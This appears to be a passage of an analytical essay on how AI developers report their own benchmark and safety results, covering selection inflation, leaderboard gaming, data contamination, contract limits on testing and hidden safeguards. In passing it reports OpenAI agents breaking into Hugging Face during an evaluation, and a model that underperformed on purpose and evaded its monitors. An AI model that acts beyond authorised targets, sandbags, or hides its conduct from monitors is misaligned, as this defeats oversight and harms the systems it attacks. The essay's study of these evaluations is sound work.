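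Unpredictable road tests are harder to repeat than fixed laboratory tests, and their results are easier to dispute. No two trips through Los Angeles traffic are the same, which made it easier for Volkswagen to blame driving patterns for its cars' high emissions. European regulators have therefore kept a fixed laboratory test and added road tests and surprise checks on cars already in use.

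## How AI developers report their own evaluations

An AI developer that evaluates its own model pays for the tests, picks the version to test, chooses the benchmarks and decides which results to publish. The results appear in two kinds of document. A release post announces the model to customers, usually with tables comparing its scores with its rivals'. A system card is a longer technical document that describes how the developer tested the model, mainly for safety.

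OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful example because the company explained many of the scores in footnotes. It has since released a successor, GPT-6.2.

### From a test run to a row in a table

OpenAI's release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows of scores. OpenAI ran its models through its API or in a research environment, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ.

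It is sometimes unclear which model answered a benchmark question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands some requests, mostly about science, to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of its tasks and counted the answers anyway, so its score for Fable 5 includes answers from both models.

Developers also choose the reasoning budget, or "effort", which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort costs more and usually, but not always, improves results. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model did best on one benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort". OpenAI's scores for Astra are "the maximum at any effort". Scores on different benchmarks may therefore come from different settings, and a customer who picks one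 setting can't expect to match them all.

The harness made the largest visible difference. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar environments where it has to discover the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in the standard one, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the higher score cost less to achieve, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

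Customers can benefit from a better harness too, so the 99.9% is a real result. But OpenAI's table puts it beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in its own harness, but it didn't give the 62.7%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, will publish both figures in future, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

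Limits on time and attempts also affect scores. On a test of attacks on recently discovered software flaws, OpenAI's table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, a limit of 300 turns had lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is 7.1 times the figure in the table but 3.4 times the higher one. On another security benchmark, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, and OpenAI put the lower figure in its table.

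Scoring requires judgement when there is no fixed answer. OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5.4, to grade the answers on a medical benchmark, including those from Anthropic's models.

OpenAI took its rivals' scores from several sources. It ran some of the tests on Claude models itself, and for another test it used results that the benchmark's authors had reproduced. Some Claude scores came from Anthropic's modified version of a test. No rival has a score in 13 of the 40 rows. For three of these, OpenAI's explanation is that Claude Fable refused most of the questions.

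Tasks missing from a rival's results can also distort a comparison. When OpenAI claimed in November that GPT-6.2 had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it noted that Fable's results excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026)).

| Choice | What OpenAI disclosed about Astra | What its score tables and footnotes leave out |
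|---|---|---|
| Version | Tests ran through the API or in a research environment | Scores for GPT-6 Astra Pro, announced in the same post |
| Reasoning budget | Each score is the best at any effort | Which effort produced each score |
| Harness and limits | Own harness on ARC-AGI-3, no six-hour limit on one security test | The score in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness |
| Attempts | Results for one and four attempts on one benchmark | Number of runs and margins of error |
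| Scoring | GPT-5.4 graded a medical benchmark | The tasks in OpenAI's internal benchmarks |
| Rivals' figures | Origin of several Claude scores | Any rival's score in 13 rows |
| Selection | Nothing | How many candidate versions OpenAI tested |

OpenAI opens the post by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". But in one of the post's own tables, Astra scores 61.2 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 and two other Anthropic models fall in between. The opening claim looks like benchmarketing, though OpenAI would have left that row out if it were set on hiding the weakness.

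The Next Web reports that a *Fortune* journalist compared archived copies of the post and found five figures altered after publication. Astra's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% on launch day or soon after, and Claude Fable 5.1's reported score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78%.

### How much the best of several tries overstates

Developers usually finish with several candidate versions of a model. If they test them all and publish only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. Halden's score was too high when it published its best run.

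Suppose that k versions all have the same true score, and that each measured score differs from it by a random error with standard error s. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score exceeds the true one by an average of s × m(k), where

m(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the chance that a draw falls below x. The formula covers every way one of the k errors can be x while the other k − 1 are smaller.

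| Versions tested (k) | Expected inflation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 27 | 2.00s |
| 50 | 2.25s |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few extra versions. Going from 1 version to 10 adds about 1.5 standard errors to the score, and going from 10 to 27 adds less than half a standard error.

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and a model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between them. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated of 10 equally good versions will be overrated by about 15 points on average, and the highest-rated of 27 by about 20.

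The errors aren't always independent. Versions of one model that take the same fixed test tend to fail the same questions, and choosing the highest-scoring version doesn't select for an error they all share. If the scores have correlation ρ, the inflation shrinks to s × √(1 − ρ) × m(k).

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of closely related models. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects on one of the benchmarks as the sample. With 27 versions, these correlations give an inflation of about 1.5s and 0.6s respectively. An outsider can't tell which correlation is closer for a real developer, because the losing versions are private. On Chatbot Arena, each version collects its own votes, so the simple formula is probably more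 accurate there.

Even without selection, a narrow lead often doesn't show that one model is better than another. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on another leaderboard and found that in 391 of them the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that developers had been privately testing many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena. They analysed data on two million votes and 243 models, and found 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. A developer could publish the score of the version it preferred and keep the other scores private. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the leaderboard's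 operators about how they treated its model.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way (a standard error of about 10). When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that second gap may have been a real difference in quality.

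The paper's simulation is less convincing. In the summary of findings, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 raises it by only about 50. More versions should give a larger gain, so the two figures can't describe the same set-up. The operator, now called Arena, objected that the size of the effect came from a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily.

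Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives the same result if the standard error is about 5, which is plausible because quadrupling the votes halves the error. The two sides therefore agree on the mechanism, and much of their disagreement about the size of the gain is about how many votes each score is based on.

Arena also argued that the identical copies' scores didn't really differ because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, and it supports the researchers' complaint, because random error was enough to move a model past four others, and a developer with many private entries could keep the one that scored highest by chance.

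Arena's better argument was that votes keep coming in after a developer chooses a version, which reduces the inflation in its score. If a version had 3,000 votes when it was chosen and then collects 3,000 more, the inflation falls by half. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it.

Developers can still gain an advantage when votes are fresh, because each vote gives them an example of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the related test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that training on similar questions helps, but it doesn't measure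 how much a model's rating on Arena itself would rise.

Meta's Llama 4 showed what a developer could gain by adapting a model to LMArena's voters. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", in an announcement that Willison reproduced. Customers could not download that version, which resembled the benchmark specials of the 1990s database industry. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, and The Decoder (2025) noticed that its answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

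In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the benchmark's operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experimented with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions. When the operator tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

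Arena then tightened its rules in ways that would have caught Llama 4. Under the April 2026 policy set out in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena keeps a rating earned before release marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer whose model goes on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

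But developers may still test several private versions and learn the results without publishing them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a strict limit, such as three versions at a time. The 2026 policy does neither, so it relies on new votes to gradually reduce the inflation.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, o3, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, compared with about 2% for the best models then available. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested it and found that it solved about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the gap as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks closely.

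There were innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a very large reasoning budget. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%. The model had also changed. According to Dataconomy, ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was tuned for chat and product use and came with smaller computing budgets. Epoch had also used a newer and larger set of problems.

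OpenAI's 25% score was real, but it came from a system that nobody could buy. The o3 model that customers could pay for four months after the announcement solved well under half as many of the problems. In 2026, OpenAI at least stated below the Astra tables that the scores were the best at any effort level.

OpenAI had also helped fund the benchmark, but this became public only when it announced o3's record score. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). OpenAI had received many of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that "we should have pushed harder" to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians.

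To guard against training on the answers, Epoch had OpenAI's verbal agreement not to do it and a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see. The separate set is much better protection, because a model that had memorised the shared answers would do noticeably worse on it, while outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a verbal promise. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI broke its promise, but the late disclosure made a good benchmark look compromised.

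### Leaked answers and faulty answer keys

A developer can follow a benchmark's rules and still get a misleading score if the answers have leaked or the answer key is wrong. OpenAI found both faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that it published in 2024. Developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

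Like SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark checks a model's code with hidden tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In many cases, the hidden tests required a detail that the instructions did not mention, such as a function with a particular name. In others, they checked for features that nobody had asked for.

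Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about three percentage points for honest improvement.

The answers had leaked because the original fixes are public and AI developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled when the program's developers had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required.

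OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one of its own GPT-5.2 models and two competitors' models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 rounds per task to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the instructions for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. The results are good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but they don't show how much this raised each model's score.

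OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its models had memorized much less of it. But Dan and colleagues found that SWE-Bench Pro also had many faulty tasks.

Tests written after a model's training are a better defence against leaks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have learned about those flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so the drop doesn't measure contamination. Still, a reader who saw only the 100% would have a very different idea of what the model can do.

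Developers occasionally disclose contamination only when they correct an earlier report. Anthropic first wrote that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public practice set of ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle benchmark. Its corrected *System Card* (2025) says that the training data also included the public test set. The first version charted scores on that test set, and Anthropic replaced them with scores on a third set of puzzles, which it had not trained on.

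### Safety results in system cards

Developers usually write their own safety tests, and a perfect score can mean that the test was too easy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether it attacks anything beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none.

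The release post doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't work out how high the true rate might still be, as they could with Halden's 200 emails. If a developer trains a model on situations like those in the test, a clean result may show only that the model learned those situations, much as contamination raises a programming score. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the test related to Astra's training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It listed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limitations.

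AI developers often correct their published results. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's results on a health benchmark because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. Readers can see from OpenAI's change log that a figure changed, but the company also edited the release post without marking the changes.

OpenAI warns that safety scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it keeps changing its policies, grading methods and test data. It retests older models to provide a comparison, but readers then depend on OpenAI for both numbers. A card may also leave out some products, as the GPT-5.4 card did with the Pro version.

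The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. It covers far more than safety tests, including training data and how people use the models. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers changed some criteria and added new companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive. The range of scores is more informative, because IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business.

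### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to test their own models. They can run a model without its safeguards, which outsiders usually can't. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers could not evaluate it. OpenAI also has data that nobody else could use. It replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's programming work and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

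Developers also know how to get the most out of their own models. This can be unfair to rivals in a sales comparison, but the public needs it in a test for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may also find the best harness. OpenAI removed the time limit from one hacking test for this reason. It concluded that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework, meaning Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

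Developers do publish unfavorable results about their own models. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Most of the developers' figures also matched Epoch's own in its comparison of science scores, which is further reason not to assume bad faith.

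These are strong arguments for letting developers run the tests, but they don't settle who should decide which results get published. The developer chooses which unflattering results to include in a system card. Outsiders have no list of the tests it ran, so they can't tell what share of the unflattering results it included.

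## What AI contracts let outsiders test and publish

Anyone who pays can usually send questions to a leading model through its API and score the answers, so outsiders don't have to rely on the results a developer selects. But customers first have to accept the developer's terms, which control how they use the model and sometimes what they publish about it. At least two AI companies have adopted versions of the database industry's DeWitt clause. Others have no benchmark ban, but their rules on competition and misuse can still hinder testing.

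### Benchmark clauses in AI contracts

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, went further than Oracle by banning the test itself as well as publication. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) for business customers, dated 9 June, forbade these customers to use tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". A company that ran a benchmark on Grok and two rival models before choosing one would have broken the rule, even if it never published the scores.

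xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 May, still contained the ban and added that xAI could respond to violations with "immediate account termination". The terms also allowed xAI to use anonymised data about its customers' activity for its own "benchmarking".

Independent scores for Grok appeared despite the ban. On 1 September, less than four months after xAI renewed it, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Grok 4.6 at 61 on its Intelligence Index. The testing company may have had xAI's permission, or xAI may not have objected, but either way the clause let xAI decide which testers to tolerate.

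xAI's successor, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), removed the ban from the general restrictions in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October. Customers must still follow a separate acceptable use policy, which the company can change. The new terms also keep an older and less conspicuous rule, under which "performance information relating to the Services" is the company's confidential information. A benchmark score is performance information on any ordinary reading. A customer can therefore probably run a benchmark but needs written approval to publish the result, much as under Oracle's clause.

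This rule is easy to miss because it is in a definition, with no mention of benchmarks. The definition also covers fees and prices, so a customer could not publish a privately negotiated price, even though a TPC full disclosure report would have to include it.

A customer would have a reasonable argument against the rule. The definition begins with information that one party "disclosed" to the other, and a customer who puts 500 questions to Grok has measured the score rather than received it from the vendor. The agreement also gives customers ownership of the model's answers, so they could perhaps publish all 500 and let readers count the correct ones. Publishing would still be risky, because a court might disagree. The agreement limits most damages to the fees for the previous 12 months, but that limit doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality, so a customer who spent $200 on a test could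 face a much larger claim.

Cognition, which makes the AI programming system Devin, has a more traditional ban. The 15 January version of its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) lets customers test its products but forbids them to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Customers may build competing products with Cognition's written approval, but the publication ban has no such exception.

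When Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024, it advertised that Devin had solved 13.86% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. In January 2025 the research company Answer.AI reported that, over a month of use, Devin had completed 3 of 20 tasks, failed at 14 and given inconclusive results on 3. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and Answer.AI chose them itself. Still, buyers could learn from the review how Devin had performed on an outsider's work. A customer bound by the 2026 terms could not publish a similar review.

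A November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* does not forbid customers from running benchmarks or publishing the results. Under these terms, the model's answers are the customer's own confidential information, which the customer may reveal. The restriction that matters most to testers is a ban on using the services "to build a competing product or service".

| Terms | Running a benchmark | Publishing the result | Competing use | Cutting off access |
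|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, June 2025 | Forbidden | Performance information is confidential | No developing similar or competing products | Immediate suspension for a material breach |
| Cognition, January 2026 | No ban | Forbidden | No competing products or AI training without written approval | Suspension or termination for breaking a restriction |
| SpaceXSI, October 2026 | No ban in the agreement's own restrictions | Performance information is confidential | No training AI systems on the model's answers unless the order allows it | Suspension, usually after at least two business days to fix the breach |
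| Anthropic, November 2026 copy | No ban | No ban | No competing products or AI models without approval | Suspension if Anthropic reasonably believes a customer broke a restriction |

A customer's rights can also depend on which company it buys a model from. Customers who got Google's models through Databricks were still under a publication ban in November 2025, while Amazon applies its reciprocal clause to its cloud services.

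### Rules that restrict testers indirectly

Many AI companies forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did in its December 2024 terms of use. The rule is meant to prevent misuse, but it also restricts testing, because the only way to find out whether a safeguard works is to try to get past it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, probably in dozens of different ways, and the company's monitoring software may not be able to distinguish these requests from real misuse. xAI's old clause was especially broad because it also banned attempts to "probe" or "penetrate" the service, which describes most safety testing.

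A company that suspects a violation can act without suing. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its usage policy. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed, but accepts no liability for any loss. Under xAI's May 2026 terms, the company could close an account at any time, at its sole discretion, without refunding prepaid fees. The October terms provide for 30 days' notice and a refund for the unused period if the company ends the agreement without a breach. They also let SpaceXSI "throttle or block specific Inputs or Outputs" without notice if it reasonably suspects a violation. A tester whose requests were slowed or blocked might record the result as a fault in the model.

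If a vendor suspends a research group's account, the group can lose much more than the one study. A university laboratory may use the same account for all its work, so a student who tests a safeguard puts everyone else's projects at risk. Consumer Reports could buy a product from another shop if a retailer refused to serve it, but a suspended laboratory can get the same model elsewhere only if another cloud company offers it.

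Testers who get a model before its release usually face stricter rules. SpaceXSI's terms make any non-public test version confidential, so a tester who finds a serious fault needs permission to publish it. A company has a good reason to keep an unfinished product secret, and many faults will be fixed before release. But without permission, the tester can't publicly show that a fault existed or that the company knew about it.

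Bans on competing use make independent testing harder because many of the people best able to test AI models also build them. Some of the researchers who exposed private testing on Chatbot Arena worked for Cohere, which sells its own models. Anthropic's ban also covers helping someone else build a competing product. Measuring Claude's score on a public benchmark is probably allowed, but a laboratory that uses the results to decide how to improve its own model comes closer to breaking the ban.

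Training a grader is another unclear case. Researchers often need to mark thousands of written answers, and one cheap way is to train a small model on marks given by a large one. Anthropic's terms forbid this only if the small model competes with Anthropic's, which is debatable. SpaceXSI's clearer, stricter rule bars customers from training any AI system on its models' answers unless their order allows it.

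AI developers test their rivals' models. OpenAI itself ran the tests behind some of the Claude scores in its release post for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic might have consented, or it might not regard a published comparison as building a competing product. A large developer can publish a comparison without knowing whether the contract allows it, but a doctoral student may not want to take that risk.

### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

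A dispute over Midjourney, an image generator, showed why researchers worried about losing their accounts. Around the end of 2023, the film artist Reid Southen found that short prompts could make Midjourney produce images very close to frames from well-known films. Midjourney closed his account after he posted his first results, and he had to open new ones to continue the work. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the findings in January 2024.

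That March, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. Hundreds of researchers and other experts signed an open letter supporting the idea.

The proposal had two parts because researchers risked both lawsuits and account suspensions. The legal part was a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research, provided that the researchers followed accepted rules for reporting flaws. Software companies already made similar promises to people who looked for security holes. The technical part would protect researchers' accounts. This is harder because an automatic filter detects dangerous requests but not the purpose behind them, and a criminal could also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that universities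 or other trusted bodies could vet researchers on the companies' behalf, or that companies could give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals.

They did not want the companies to do the vetting, because a company that approves each researcher can favour friendly ones. Several developers already ran researcher access programmes but chose the participants themselves. A DeWitt clause that allows publication with consent has the same weakness.

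Companies adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft, though it remained somewhat unclear which activities were covered. In 2025 many of the same researchers proposed standard reports for AI flaws and a central body to pass them on, because one flaw often affects several companies' models.

Some developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws in a model's safeguards. Anthropic lists one among its protections for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A bounty permits participants to do things that the usage policy would otherwise forbid. However, the company decides which flaws qualify, so a bounty for getting a model to give biological weapons advice doesn't help a researcher who wants to study political bias in its answers.

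OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls outside evaluations critical and recommends ways to design them. Its advice on method is useful to evaluators who already have access, but doesn't protect a researcher's account.

Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption covering research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. Federal law forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, and the Office considers exemptions every three years. It rejected this one in October 2024. It reasoned that the obstacles supporters described, such as account suspensions and terms of service, came mostly from the companies and not from the law on digital locks, so an exemption would not remove them.

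This reasoning seems right. An exemption could have protected the researchers from one kind of lawsuit, but it could not have forced Midjourney to reopen Southen's account.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist with a law degree, and Mark Lemley, a law professor, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms.

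A company that owns the copyright in a program can license it on conditions, and anyone who breaks them may be infringing copyright, for which the law provides strong remedies. But American copyright requires a human author. Henderson and Lemley argue that a model's answers mostly have no human author, and that its weights, the numbers produced by training, probably don't qualify for copyright either. If so, the companies may have no copyright in either to license. Anthropic's terms seem to allow for this possibility, since they give customers Anthropic's rights in the answers "if any".

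The company could still sue for breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley argue that federal copyright law overrides contract claims that try to create something like copyright in material that copyright leaves free. Courts disagree about how broadly this applies. The song-lyrics website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and in 2022 an appeals court held that copyright law overrode its contract claim.

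Henderson and Lemley also think that anti-hacking laws offer the companies limited help. They expect bans on competing products to do worse in court than bans on harmful uses, because a ban on competition conflicts more directly with public policy. When they wrote, no AI developer had sued for damages or a court order to enforce such terms, although users routinely broke them.

Their argument is stronger against rules about reusing a model's answers than against publication bans. A tester who reports that a model solved 62% of a set of problems hasn't copied anything. The company would be enforcing a promise to keep quiet, as in an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and copyright law may not affect such a promise. The tester might do better to rely on the Consumer Review Fairness Act, if it covers business customers, or to show, as New York's attorney general did in the Network Associates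 case, that the company had presented its ban deceptively.

Weakening these terms would also take away a tool that developers use against people who misuse models, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid, so that a private company can't ban useful research along with fraud.

A contract term can deter researchers even if a court wouldn't enforce it. If a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $300,000 to defend, the expected cost is $3,000, which might be more than the whole budget for the test. A researcher who is sued would face the full $300,000. A university's lawyers may also refuse to approve a study that plainly breaks a contract, even if they expect the term to fail in court.

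### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A developer can also enforce its terms through the product itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included safeguards against using the model to develop rival AI systems. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the ban through software would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It said it worried that other developers would build equally dangerous systems sooner, without adequate safety measures.

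The safeguards used classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic, to detect work on the most advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips or building systems that spread training across many computers. Fable 5 openly passed flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8. The first version of the card, however, said that the safeguards for AI development "will not be visible to the user" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

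Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic said it could weaken the model by changing the text of a request before the model processed it, making a small adjustment to the model through extra training, or using steering vectors, which are patterns added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers found the paragraph in the 319-page card within hours and objected strongly. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use the model for frontier research.

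Anthropic backed down within two days. It told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes its explanation to developers. Anthropic said it had wanted to release the model quickly, and a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it until they find a way around it. An invisible one, it said, can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. The revised system card of 11 June describes a visible switch to an Opus model instead.

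The reason makes sense, but hidden safeguards would have made some independent tests worthless. The 0.03% figure is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with AI research. A benchmark on building training systems might have triggered the safeguards on nearly every task. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, Fable 5 would normally solve 80% of them, and the safeguards cut its success rate to 30% on 40 of the 200. The tester would measure 70%. Repeating the test would give about the same result, so the tester would have no reason to suspect interference.

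Such a test could also have given false support to one of Anthropic's safety claims. The Anthropic card concludes that the underlying model is not close to replacing the company's own researchers, based on internal use and measurements and on outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An independent researcher who checked this conclusion on the public product would have tested a model that Anthropic had deliberately made worse at the relevant work, and the low score would have seemed to confirm the conclusion.

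Unlike Volkswagen, Anthropic published its policy on the day of the release, and its safeguards responded to the subject of a request, not to signs of a test. Testers therefore had at least a general warning, but they could not have identified the affected answers, except perhaps by comparing models. If Fable 5 had beaten Opus 4.8 on every kind of programming except AI development, for instance, a careful tester might have guessed why.

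### Scoring a model that hands over its work

Visible safeguards solve this problem. On the API, the revised Fable 5 blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason. Customers can instead turn on a fallback, which sends the request to another model and records the change. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers had to choose between a "pure" evaluation of Fable 5's own abilities and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks.

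Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much the scoring of fallbacks can matter. In September, the benchmarking company tested Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, with two Opus models as fallbacks. The combination scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, but 79.03% when every task that used a fallback counted as a failure. Fallbacks affected 23 of 267 tasks, and the difference between the scores implies that 16 of those 23 succeeded.

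Blocked tasks count as failures in the lower figure, and the higher one includes tasks another model solved, so neither measures what Fable 5.1 could do without safeguards. The 85% figure is the relevant one for a customer who will use the fallback. Testing how dangerous the underlying model is requires access to a version without the safeguards, which Anthropic gives only to partners it has approved.

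Vals AI also tested Fable 5.1 on the kind of work that Anthropic had secretly restricted in June. Vals AI's RSI Index has five tasks in which a model does language-model research on its own. Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 32.10%. The gap is small enough that a few requests passed to an Opus model could affect the comparison, so readers need the number of these fallbacks as well as the score.

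## Outside evaluation of frontier models

Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 through a service that any customer can buy. Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and the academics who run leaderboards mostly work this way too. Other evaluators get access that isn't for sale, such as a model without its safeguards or a desk in the developer's office. They include METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. This access lets them answer questions that a customer can't, but the developer usually decides whether to grant it.

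### Testing what anyone can buy

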